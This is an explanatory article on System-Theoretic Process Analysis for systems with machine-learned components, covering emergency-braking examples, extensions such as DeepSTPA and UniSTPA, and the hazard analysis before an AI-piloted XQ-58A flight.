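# STPA hazard analysis for systems with machine-learned components

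## How STPA works and what a learned component changes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding how an engineered system could cause harm, ideally before it is built. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it, and engineers have used it in aviation, spaceflight, defence, nuclear power and the car industry. Since about 2015, analysts have also tried it on learning-enabled systems. These contain at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour is fitted to data or reward rather than specified by a programmer. A typical example is a camera system trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise pedestrians.

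### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In most older hazard analysis methods, the analyst divides the system into parts, asks how each part might fail, and combines the answers. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that this works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, which was a good enough assumption for electromechanical machines but is a poor one for systems with a lot of software.

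Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. The legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors sent a brief signal. The software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The vibration was within the design specification and the computer acted as specified (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*), so a search for broken parts would have found none.

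Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers such cases by treating safety as a control problem. A controller sends control actions (commands or constraints) to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, its internal picture of the process. Accidents come from inadequate control, and component failure is only one of its causes. In the lander, the process model indicated that the craft was on the ground while it was still in the air.

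Most of the evidence that this wider view helps comes from case reports. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and others, but this is the developers' own summary. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. The analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the start.

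### One brake command, step by step

Leveson and Thomas describe four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. Qi, Dong and colleagues' *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) has five because it lists the derivation of safety requirements separately, as does *RL-STPA* (2026). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) has three. These versions differ mostly in how they divide the work into steps, because the four-step version also produces requirements, first from the unsafe control actions and then from the loss scenarios.

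Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, brakes when a collision is near and the driver has not reacted enough. In a conventional version, programmers write all the software that decides whether something is in the way.

The analysis begins with a loss, which is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent. One example from the Handbook's automotive list is "loss of life or serious injury to people". The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. An example from the same list is that the vehicle does not maintain a safe distance from nearby objects. A hazard has to describe the whole vehicle. "Brake failure" would not qualify because it names one possible cause, which makes the analyst less likely to consider the others.

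The control structure is a diagram of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. Here, the AEB controller sends the command "brake" to the brakes, which slow the car. A radar and a camera send the controller feedback about the road ahead. The driver is a second controller who can apply the same brakes.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to the hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) can take four forms.

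| Type | Unsafe control action for "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The AEB controller does not brake when a pedestrian is on a collision course and the driver has not reacted |
| Given | The AEB controller brakes when the road ahead is clear and another car is following closely |
| Wrong time or order | The AEB controller starts to brake only when the car is too near the pedestrian to stop |
| Wrong duration | The AEB controller releases the brakes while the car is still closing on the pedestrian |

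Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, though the "given" type has variants, such as braking too weakly. Every entry needs a context, because whether braking is safe depends on the situation. That context must be the true state of the road. "Does not brake when it wrongly registers a clear road" would be a mistake in this table, since it already contains a cause. The analyst also may not remove the first entry because the driver could still brake, since STPA is a worst-case method and safeguards can fail.

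In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes by writing loss scenarios. A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action occurs, or why the system does not carry out a safe one. For example, the brakes might not respond to the command. For the first row, the analyst works backwards from the controller's failure to brake, which probably means that its process model contained no obstacle. Suppose the programmers wrote a rule to discard stationary radar objects so that the car would not brake for signs and parked vehicles. If a pedestrian stands still in the lane, the radar correctly detects an object, but the rule discards it and the process model shows a clear road. As with the lander, every part has worked as its designers specified.

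Requirements follow fairly directly from the UCA and the scenario. Inverting the UCA gives a constraint on the controller, which must brake when a pedestrian is on a collision course and the driver has not reacted. The scenario adds a narrower requirement that the software must not discard a stationary object in the lane until the camera has ruled out a pedestrian. An engineer can find the rule that violates this requirement, change it and check the change.

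### A trained detector in the same loop

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian AEB that uses a trained detector instead of a hand-written one and runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to detect pedestrians. If the network detects one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules check whether the result is physically plausible. A brake manager sends the brake command only if both checks pass.

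The team identified two hazards in a workshop that followed automotive safety practice and was not part of an STPA. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. In STPA's terms, the "brake" command is unsafe because it is "not given" in the first case and "given" in the second. The table needs no new row because its entries describe the command and the true state of the road, and neither depends on how the detector was built.

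The table also helps interpret SMIRK's test results. On the team's internal test images of scenes within 50 metres, the pedestrian network alone produced 173 misses and 186 false detections. Adding the second network cut false detections to 13 but raised misses to 193, so a safeguard against one unsafe control action made the other slightly more frequent. Borg and colleagues caution that these counts do not translate directly into braking errors, because a badly fitting box around a real pedestrian also counts as a false detection.

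A learned component makes loss scenarios harder to explain. The analyst can still write that the process model lacked the pedestrian because the network reported none. But no written rule explains why the network missed the pedestrian. Its output depends on a large set of numerical weights, so the analyst has to examine the training that produced them. Borg and colleagues wrote twenty requirements for their data alone, including that the images must cover distances from 10 to 100 metres and that every pedestrian must be correctly labelled. Wrong labels could teach the network to ignore people who are plainly visible. They designed SMIRK for upright pedestrians only, so the network has not learned to detect a person who has fallen in the road. In the simulator's catalogue of figures, all children are boys and all road workers are men. Architecture matters too, since extra layers improve accuracy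 but take longer to compute, and a slow detector can delay a correct "brake" command.

The control loop diagram, with its radar, camera, controller and brakes, has no box for any of this. But Leveson and Thomas count development processes among the means of controlling safety, so it is debatable whether the fault lies with STPA or with the diagrams people usually draw.

The missing activities belong to the model lifecycle, which Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide into four stages. Qi and colleagues adopt the division under slightly different names:

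- **Data preparation:** developers collect examples, label them and add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain.
- **Training:** developers choose a type of model, the settings of the training algorithm (hyperparameters) and a loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce and has nothing to do with losses in STPA.
- **Evaluation:** developers test the model on data kept apart from the training data.
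- **Deployment:** developers build the model into the larger system, monitor it and update it.

The process is circular because data from operation can be used to retrain the model. A model update then installs the retrained version, either during maintenance or while the system runs. Ashmore and colleagues also note that the data encode the requirements developers want the model to meet. A reviewer could check the hand-written detector's specification and find that it omitted the motionless pedestrian. A gap in the training data is also a missing requirement, but it is harder for a safety analyst to find because the requirements were never written down.

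Reinforcement learning changes the first stage. Developers let a program, the agent, act in an environment, often a simulation, instead of fitting a model to labelled examples. The agent receives the state of the environment, takes an action and gets a reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to increase the total reward. During training, the agent has to try unfamiliar actions (exploration) as well as repeat those that have brought high rewards (exploitation). In a deep Q-network, a common design, a neural network estimates the Q-value of each available action, which is the future reward to expect from it. Qi and colleagues therefore replace data preparation with environment preparation, in which developers create the simulated scenarios and define the reward function.

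An AEB controller trained this way might lose many points for hitting a pedestrian and a few for braking needlessly. If the developers set the penalty for needless braking too high, the highest-scoring policy may brake too late. The conventional system's UCA table already had an entry for braking at the wrong time, but here the cause is a penalty in the reward function, which is not on the diagram either.

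### What the 2023 survey found

Qi and colleagues surveyed how analysts had dealt with this in practice. They searched titles and abstracts for "STPA" or "STAMP" combined with "Learning Enabled Systems", "Robotics & Autonomous Systems" or "Machine Learning", and selected 144 papers. They cut these to 59 by removing papers that mentioned STPA only in passing, then to 31 by removing duplicates and papers that did not treat STPA and learning as a single topic. The final 31 were published between 2015 and 2023.

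The survey compares the papers by the property analysed, the object of study, changes to the method, the results of the analysis, and the process modelled as control loops. All 31 deal with safety; five also cover security, two privacy and one reliability. Road vehicles are the most common object, with eleven papers in the survey's table. Every analysis produced safety requirements, and a few also produced test cases or new system architectures. The table marks 14 papers as using unmodified STPA, but that is probably too many, because the survey's text lists three of them as examples of STPA's security or privacy variants. The abstract of one of the three, *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019), mentions the security variant, STPA-Sec.

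On the fifth perspective the result is lopsided. Only two of the 31 papers modelled development as well as operation.

It is less clear how many of the 31 papers concern learned components. The search accepted "Robotics & Autonomous Systems" as an alternative to the terms about learning, so it let in systems that may have no trained component. None of the 31 titles mentions machine learning. One refers to a "society of AI/IoT", and another involves ChatGPT, but as an aid to the analyst. A paper on smart televisions adapts STPA to privacy. Another, listed in the table under autonomous ships, studies how people operate an emergency shutdown system during ship-to-ship refuelling with liquefied natural gas. Even the AEB paper by Sharma and colleagues, whose subject is close to the example above, lists contributions on combining safety and security analysis but none on a trained component. Titles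 and abstracts can't settle the question, because a paper on self-driving cars may well include trained perception without mentioning it there. Still, the survey looks more like a review of STPA for autonomous systems than for learned ones.

This affects how well supported its two conclusions are. The first gap that Qi and colleagues identify is that most studies look only at operation after deployment, although the root cause of a learned component's failure may lie in its data, training or architecture. The argument is sound, and SMIRK's data requirements illustrate it well, but the finding about practice is weaker because some of the studies covered systems, such as a crane or a ship, that contained no trained model and so had no training to examine.

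The second gap is a lack of detail. In all the surveyed studies, the smallest unit on the diagram was a whole component, so a neural network would appear as a single box. Qi and colleagues argue that this is enough for ordinary hardware and software, which engineers understand, but that with a neural network it can be more effective to locate a cause in a particular layer. To demonstrate this, they offer DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that draws both the training stages and the network's layers as further control loops.

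## Modelling training steps and network layers as control loops

The case for DeepSTPA starts from the limits of what engineers can learn after a failure. Driving records might show that an AEB system missed a pedestrian at dusk, but not that the developers had collected few pictures taken at dusk. If the control structure covers only the car, an analyst can trace the failure back to the trained network but no further.

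One company may own the data, another may train the model, and a third may build it into a vehicle that somebody else drives. Qi and colleagues also want the analysis to cover the activities of all four. STPA suits this fairly well because it already treats people and organisations as controllers.

They argue more briefly for analysing the network's individual layers. They say that identifying the layer behind a hazard helps to locate the cause and can make the hazard easier to remove, and that the approach fits with existing research on explaining and verifying neural networks.

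### The two axes of DeepSTPA

DeepSTPA keeps the five STPA steps that Qi and colleagues list and mainly changes the second, the control structure. It keeps the usual loop of sensors, controller and actuators on the diagram and adds new loops around it.

The horizontal axis follows the model lifecycle. Data preparation passes a dataset to training, training passes a model to evaluation, and evaluation passes the tested model to deployment. Solid arrows mark these handovers as control actions, and dashed arrows mark feedback, such as test results that send developers back to training. This use of "control action" is looser than Leveson and Thomas's because it includes data as well as commands, but it is defensible, since a dataset constrains what a network can learn.

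The vertical axis adds detail by showing the layers of a learned component that would be a single box in standard STPA. In an image network, these typically include convolutional layers, which extract features such as edges; pooling layers, which shrink the data while keeping the main features; and fully connected layers, which combine the results using a table of weights. The diagram also includes the developers' activities, so the analyst can ask the same questions about a person choosing a training setting as they normally would about a brake controller.

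### A braking agent trained by reward

The main case study is an AEB system controlled by a deep Q-network. Qi and colleagues model the agent that Chae, Kang and colleagues trained in a simulator to brake for a pedestrian crossing an urban road (*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Every tenth of a second, the agent receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's relative position over the last five time steps, and chooses either no braking or one of three braking strengths. The network that makes this choice has five hidden layers and about 23,000 weights.

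The analysis begins with three losses ("mishaps" in DeepSTPA): damage to the vehicle, damage to surrounding assets, and human injury. In the control structure, environment preparation replaces data preparation, as it does for reinforcement learning generally.

Chae and colleagues' simulation shows why the diagram should include this stage. Their simulated pedestrians cross at between 2 and 4 metres per second, but an ordinary walking pace is about 1.4, so the agent never trained on anyone walking normally. It may still handle such pedestrians, and Chae and colleagues report that it behaved well in scenarios that included the AEB test of Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme. But an analyst who looked only at the finished car would have little reason to check how it responds to people walking at normal speed.

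Qi and colleagues identify five unsafe control actions. The right-hand column relates each of them to Chae and colleagues' agent.

| UCA | What goes wrong | In the braking agent |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The reward design is incomplete | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as the speed of impact |
| UCA-2 | The hyperparameters are wrong | The learning rate, for example, is too high for training to settle |
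| UCA-3 | The agent gives no correct action signal | The brakes do not receive the command that the situation requires |
| UCA-4 | The kernel or stride is too large | No counterpart |
| UCA-5 | The estimated Q-value differs from the true one | The agent misjudges which braking action is best |

UCA-3 resembles an entry in an ordinary STPA table. The others concern development or the inside of the network, so an analyst would not find them from a diagram of the car alone.

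UCA-4 fits the case badly. A convolutional layer scans an image through a small window, the kernel, which moves in steps of a fixed length, the stride. If either is too large, the layer can lose small details such as a distant pedestrian. This hazard is real for camera-based systems, but Chae and colleagues' network receives fifteen numbers instead of an image, and all its layers are fully connected, so it has no kernel or stride to set. UCA-4 seems to be based on a general picture of neural networks rather than on the agent under analysis.

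UCA-1 is easier to connect to the agent, because Chae and colleagues publish their reward function. With their weights filled in, the reward at each time step is:

reward = −(0.001 × d² + 0.1) × Δv − (0.01 × v² + 100, if the car hits the pedestrian)

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, v is the car's speed in metres per second, and Δv is the speed lost in that step. The first part discourages braking too early by penalising it heavily when the pedestrian is far away. The second part is the penalty for a collision. Chae and colleagues included the speed term because without it the agent would have no reason to slow down once a collision was unavoidable. A reward function without that term would be a clear example of UCA-1.

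Including the term may not be enough, because its weight is small. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 102.8 points at 60 km/h and 100.7 at 30 km/h, so halving the impact speed reduces it by about two points. At a distance of ten metres, braking enough to lose that much speed incurs a penalty of about 1.7 points. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the agent therefore gains less than half a point by making an unavoidable crash much less severe. It did brake fully in such cases in the tests, but the margin is small for a choice that could decide whether a pedestrian survives.

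### From a wrong estimate to a training requirement

UCA-5 depends on the agent's selection rule, which is to take the action with the highest estimated Q-value (argmax). Suppose only the strongest braking can still prevent a collision. The numbers below are invented but on the scale of Chae and colleagues' rewards.

| Action | True Q-value | Every estimate 10 too low | One estimate far too high |
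|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | −102 | −112 | −102 |
| Weak (2.9 m/s²) | −102 | −112 | −102 |
| Medium (5.9 m/s²) | −101 | −111 | −2 |
| Strong (9.8 m/s²) | −3 | −13 | −3 |
| **Agent's choice** | **Strong** | **Strong** | **Medium** |

Every estimate in the third column is wrong, but their order is unchanged and the car stops in time. In the last column, three of the four estimates are exactly right, but the car hits the pedestrian. The size of the error therefore matters less than whether it changes which action ranks highest. A requirement that limited only the average error could miss such a change.

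To write a loss scenario, the analyst has to explain why the network's Q-value estimates differ from the true values. The true values are unknown during training, so the algorithm compares each estimate with a slightly better informed one, which is the reward the agent has just received plus the network's discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. This only works for situations the agent meets often enough, which may not include those just before a collision, where the estimates matter most for safety.

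Chae and colleagues ran into this problem. Their algorithm stored recent experience in a replay memory of 10,000 time steps and drew 32 of them at random for each round of training. Collisions were rare, so few of the stored steps involved one and the network had little chance to learn from them. They therefore created a second store, the "trauma memory", which held up to 1,000 steps from collisions, and added ten of these to every round. The total reward then settled at a high level after about 2,000 episodes, whereas the policy kept fluctuating without the trauma memory.

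In STPA terms, rare collisions are the scenario behind UCA-5, and the requirement is that every training round include a minimum number of collision steps. An engineer can check this by reading the training code. A poor learning rate or too little exploration could produce the same gap and would need their own requirements.

The trained agent then went through 10,000 simulated trials at each of several times to collision. It avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds. With less time it sometimes collided, which Chae and colleagues attribute to cars going too fast to stop in time even under full braking.

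### Four ways to give the wrong thing

During development, the standard table of unsafe control actions becomes rather lopsided. Developers almost always do hand over a dataset or a group of settings, so "not given" seldom applies, and most problems end up under "given". Qi and colleagues therefore divide that type into four:

- **Wrong:** a value or setting is incorrect, such as a label that does not match the object in the picture.
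- **Invalid:** the data are unusable, possibly because they conflict with another component.
- **Incomplete:** something is missing, such as part of the data or one of the hyperparameters.
- **Perturbed:** an outside attacker has altered the data.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) had already used these four words in an adaptation of HAZOP. HAZOP is a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to each part of a design.

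Only the "perturbed" subtype brings security into the analysis, since it assumes that somebody intends harm. The boundary between "wrong" and "incomplete" is less clear. A reward function that gives too little weight to impact speed is wrong and one that ignores it is incomplete, but both could produce nearly the same behaviour. The subtypes are probably most useful as prompts for a team to look beyond the first problem it thinks of.

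A second case study applies them to an underwater vehicle that detects obstacles with YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in images and draws a box around each one. The final paper leaves this case to the project's GitHub repository, but an earlier version includes part of it. One unsafe control action in the earlier version is "data with wrong labels". The scenario is human error by a developer, and the requirement is a sanity check on the labels. Another is a wrong choice of hyperparameters or model design. Qi and colleagues trace it to a lack of experience in designing and training models, and require checks on the architecture and on the range of each hyperparameter.

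The same case shows how an analyst uses the two axes together. Suppose the deployed detector is inaccurate and its boxes overlap poorly with the real objects. The analyst goes back along the lifecycle, from deployment through the test results to the trained model, and then down into the model's layers. One possible cause there is the non-max suppression layer. YOLOv3 often draws several boxes around a single object, and this layer is meant to keep the most confident one and discard others that overlap it by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is too high, redundant boxes remain. The requirement is to use a validated threshold, typically 0.5.

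This example traces a fault all the way to a specific number, but it is a favourable case. Qi and colleagues describe the cause as poor training of the layer, but non-max suppression in YOLOv3 has no weights to train. It is a hand-written rule with a threshold that a person chooses, so an engineer can inspect it much like the radar rule in a conventional AEB system. Tracing a fault through a convolutional layer with thousands of learned weights would be much harder.

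### UniSTPA and the highway driving function

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended STPA along the same two dimensions, lifecycle and depth, for a much larger system than a braking agent. The system steers, accelerates and brakes a car on the highway at Level 3, which means that the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver must take over when asked. It is "end-to-end", so a learned model covers the whole path from sensor data to driving commands. It is also modular, with separate parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. The parts have explicit interfaces, but developers train them together.

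Kou and colleagues define four losses. Two are familiar, injury and damage to the vehicle. The others are traffic violations or disruption, and erosion of the user's trust. They include these because a violation can precede a serious accident, and a driver who distrusts the system may misuse it. Six hazards lead to the losses:

- The car does not keep its correct position in the lane.
- It does not keep a safe distance from other road users.
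- It follows an unreasonable trajectory.
- It operates outside the conditions for which its developers designed it.
- It responds wrongly to traffic signals.
- It fails to hand over control safely when the system degrades.

The control structure has five stages, one more than the lifecycle in DeepSTPA, because it adds information gathering before data preparation. In the added stage, developers decide which roads, vehicles and conditions the training has to cover. The paper lists 14 representative unsafe control actions across the five stages.

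| Stage | UCAs listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | The scenes leave out vehicles weaving between lanes at ramps |
| Data preparation | 3 | The processing does not resolve conflicts between sensors at high speed |
| Closed-loop training | 4 | Training leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles |
| Verification | 2 | The validator misses conflicting trajectories in dense traffic |
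| Deployment | 3 | The system does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its permitted conditions |

Eleven of the 14 arise before deployment, which Kou and colleagues take as evidence that standard STPA would have missed most of them. An analysis confined to operation would not list those eleven as unsafe control actions, but it might still identify some of the same problems as causes in its loss scenarios. The paper does not report a standard STPA of the same driving function, which could have tested the claim.

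The small-obstacle example, UCA-LT1, illustrates the full analysis. The control action is training the perception module. It is unsafe because the resulting module does not reliably detect debris or fallen cargo on the road. The car may then leave its lane or come too close to other road users, the first two hazards on the list, and either hazard can lead to injury and damage.

Kou and colleagues give three causal scenarios: the highway data may contain too few examples of small obstacles, the labels for small objects in high-speed scenes may be poor, or the network's architecture may be unable to extract the features of small moving targets. One requirement addresses both data problems: the developers must build a dedicated dataset for small obstacles on high-speed roads and set annotation standards for it. Another requirement is that the architecture must extract features at several scales.

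These requirements give developers useful guidance, but they are hard to verify because they do not specify how many examples the dataset needs, how small an obstacle it must include or what detection rate the finished module must reach. The data requirements for SMIRK are easier to verify because they set a range of distances for the images.

### Modules in place of layers

Kou and colleagues analyse the model's modules, although they call them "internal layers". The difference matters because an engineer can describe what a perception module should deliver, such as the position of every vehicle nearby, and can recognise when it fails. Engineers usually can't describe what the fourth layer of a network should deliver in the same way. Modules also have interfaces, so the analyst can examine what happens between them as well as inside them.

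In UCA-LT3, the prediction and planning module misjudges whether another car is about to change lanes. Three of its scenarios resemble those for the debris: training data with too few complex lane changes, a model too simple to catch the early signs, and a loss function that gives lane-change accuracy too little weight. In the fourth, information passes between modules too slowly, so the prediction is already out of date. Each module could then be working as intended, as the parts of the Mars Polar Lander were. More training data would not fix the delay, so the requirement is a faster way for modules to share information.

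UniSTPA stops at modules and does not analyse what is inside them. When the perception module misses a piece of debris, UniSTPA can suggest that the architecture is at fault but not which part of it. *AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, goes further by combining STPA with a model of the algorithms inside each module. Its analysis of autonomous port vehicles produced 84 pairs, each consisting of a performance limitation and a condition that triggers it.

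### Sending findings from the road back to development

UniSTPA also covers what happens after release. Kou and colleagues design three monitors that run while the car is driving, and each one reports to a different stage of development:

- The EgoMotion Monitor tracks the car's own movement. Anomalies go back to data preparation, where developers can recalibrate sensors or improve the way the system combines their data.
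- The Perception Monitor assesses how well the system registers its surroundings. Defects go back to closed-loop training, where they can inform changes to the architecture or the training strategy.
- The Trajectory Monitor checks whether the planned path is reasonable. Problems go back to validation, where developers add the missing situations to the scenario library.

When a monitor detects a risk, it also triggers an immediate response, which a decision module selects from four options: asking the driver to take over, reducing performance, "functional escalation" or switching the system off.

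If the car repeatedly registered road debris too late, the Perception Monitor would trigger a response in the car each time. Its reports would also show the developers that their small-obstacle dataset still has gaps, so they could add examples and retrain the module. The dashed feedback arrows represent this flow of evidence from the road to the people who control the training.

The loop depends on the monitors detecting what the model misses, which is difficult if both rely on the same cameras and learned features. Kou and colleagues report no tests of the monitors, in simulation or on the road. They also give no rule for how much evidence should prompt a model update, or which parts of the hazard analysis to repeat before installing it.

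## Keeping the standard steps, or testing the trained policy instead

DeepSTPA and UniSTPA both need analysts who know how the developers trained the model. A flight test team deciding whether an aircraft is safe to fly may not have that knowledge. The team can still use standard STPA and draw the learned component as one more box, either a controller or a source of feedback.

The main argument for keeping the standard steps is that STPA has never required analysts to inspect a controller's decision rules. They already apply it to pilots and operators, whose rules nobody can inspect. The questions they ask about a pilot also work for a neural network: what the controller might do in a given context, what it might believe at the time, and what else in the system would prevent harm.

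### An aircraft flown by learned agents

On 25 July 2023, machine-learning agents controlled an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, during a three-hour US Air Force flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) describes it as the first flight of the laboratory's agents on this aircraft, after millions of hours of simulation. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), by Bowers and Thomas, describes the STPA they carried out before the flight. Bowers works for the squadron that tested the aircraft, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA Handbook.

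The agents had learned to fly by deep reinforcement learning in a simulator. They receive the state of the aircraft, its safety limits and information about other objects. They output a roll rate, a throttle setting and a load factor, which is how hard the aircraft pulls, measured in multiples of gravity. Separate programmes had built the aircraft and the agents.

The test team already had three layers of protection:

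- **The aircraft** clipped each command to a permitted range and switched the agent off if speed or altitude went out of bounds.
- **The agent** had trained to stay within the limits, and it switched itself off if it exceeded them.
- **The test procedures** let the remote pilot disable the agent at any time and required this if the aircraft passed certain limits.

Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the three layers could cope, rather than trying to predict its behaviour.

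The control structure has about ten boxes, and the agent is only one of them. A test conductor coordinates a remote pilot, an autonomy operator and the pilot of a crewed chase aircraft by voice. The software includes the command limiters, the automatic switch-off and a scripted manoeuvre that levels the aircraft before the remote pilot takes over.

Bowers and Thomas explain unsafe control actions using a different aircraft, the X-47B, which can land itself on a carrier. One such action is that its software might abandon a landing when too little fuel is left. In their loss scenario, the software measures a strong sideslip at altitude, infers a crosswind at the landing site and follows a rule to abort. The remote operator could force a landing but does not, because the crosswind is within limits according to a ground report and does not appear in the aircraft's own feedback. The operator expects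 a normal landing and may request another, which the software will abort again. If a learned policy replaced the hand-written rule, the analyst could no longer read the rule, but most of this scenario would still apply.

For the XQ-58A, the analysis found several gaps in the protection. The limiters checked each command separately, so they would pass a roll rate and a load factor that were safe individually but dangerous together. They also ignored earlier commands and would not stop the agent from swinging the controls back and forth ever more widely. The speed and altitude bounds for the automatic switch-off were hard to change, so the team could not test the switch-off without flying up to the real limits.

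Two more gaps concerned the handover between the agent and the remote pilot. The pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the agent was not always in control in "autonomy mode". The paper's abstract, in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, says this confusion could lead to potentially catastrophic scenarios. It also says the scripted levelling manoeuvre, meant to make the handover safe, introduced new risks.

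The team created new mitigations for the unsafe command combinations, concluded that it needed another way to enforce the flight limits, and proposed mitigations for the handover. Some remedies were makeshift because the aircraft's design was already fixed. New or changed test procedures could cover the remaining concerns, but Bowers and Thomas call that approach heavy-handed and recommend doing STPA during design.

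This is better evidence than most case reports offer, because STPA found gaps that remained after the team had finished its usual airworthiness and safety assessments. But the work took eleven days over three sessions, including training, and the same experts might have found some of these gaps with another method in that time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which uses the standard four steps for software with learned parts, also describes STPA as labour-intensive. The successful flight adds little evidence, since nobody flew the aircraft without the new mitigations.

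Treating the agent as a black box also works best when something else can take over. The XQ-58A had a remote pilot and room to recover. An AEB system with a second and a half to avoid a pedestrian has neither, so its safety depends much more on what the learned component does.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, had earlier applied STPA to a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind another. They place a filter between the network and the aircraft, which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one:

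choose u to minimise ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Here u is the whole command, x is the state of the aircraft, and each BC is a safety constraint, such as keeping a minimum distance from the lead aircraft. Because each constraint applies to the whole command, a filter like this could stop a dangerous combination that the XQ-58A's limiters would let through, if someone had written the right constraint. Hobbs and colleagues also found through the STPA that their diagram lacked several signals, including one that tells the crew the network's status.

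### A detector as a source of feedback

In cars, the learned component often handles perception while other software chooses the car's actions. Acar Celik, Putzer and colleagues, including engineers from Bosch, BMW and Continental, used STPA to derive safety requirements for such a perception component. The computer safety conference SAFECOMP lists their study in its *Program* (2022).

For example, the detector in SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian AEB, issues no brake command, so it appears on the diagram as feedback to the brake manager.

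The analyst can then work out what the feedback must provide. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 9.8 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. If the system takes half a second to respond, the car covers another 7 metres before it starts braking. The detector must therefore report the pedestrian when they are at least 17 metres away. This requirement follows from the physics of the car and would be the same for any detector.

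Turning such a requirement into one for the network is harder, because the network will miss some pedestrians at any distance. The analyst has to decide how many misses are acceptable, in what conditions, and how to measure them. Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025), in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, still count specifying such requirements systematically among the field's most significant challenges.

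ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any fault, offers a partial answer. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht et al., 2025) adapts STPA to look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, both of which the standard covers. In its example, the insufficiency is poor lane perception and the trigger is snow covering a kerb, which the car then drives over. AV-SLAF lists similar pairs for port vehicles. Such a pair identifies when perception fails, so engineers can design a test or restrict where the car drives even if nobody can explain the network's weights.

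The approach also depends on engineers choosing to analyse the perception component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that dangerous perception errors can arise even in components rated "QM". Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for malfunctions, parts with this rating need only ordinary quality management.

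### Controllers that change roles

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, also keep the four steps but argue that analysts need to interpret them differently for learned systems. They applied STPA to three systems and used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Learned component | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
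| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A clinician makes the final decision |
| Automatic insulin dosing for diabetes | Reinforcement-learning agent | Nobody approves each dose |
| Storyboards for videos | Text-to-image model | An artist uses the model as a tool |

For each system, they drew three boundaries around stages such as data collection, model development and use, and made a control diagram for each boundary. The nine diagrams cover development as well as operation, as DeepSTPA does, but they do not show the inside of the model.

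The losses are broader than in most STPA work. For the sepsis system, they include a baby's death but also the loss of patient privacy, and for the storyboards, they include the loss of creativity and diversity. STPA allows this, but people are much less likely to agree on what counts as a loss of creativity than on what counts as a crash.

PHASE's main change to the control structure is to let a component be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another. If clinicians may ignore the sepsis alert, it only informs their decisions, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert constrains what they do and effectively becomes a controller. The software is the same in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at the model would miss the difference.

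Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions into three groups. Some come from a malfunction, such as the pump not releasing enough insulin. Others come from poor design or misuse, such as a safety filter whose threshold lets harmful images through. The rest come from poor coordination, such as developers receiving incomplete safety requirements. These groups describe where a problem starts, so they can supplement STPA's four standard types but not replace them.

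In the fourth step, PHASE adds a class of loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than the safeguards around it. The change may come from retraining, an update or wider use. For example, if a hospital started using the sepsis alert for full-term babies, the model would be the same, but its training data would no longer match the patients, and the clinicians' sense of when to trust it would be out of date. In the insulin case, the agent may keep adapting its policy while it treats the patient.

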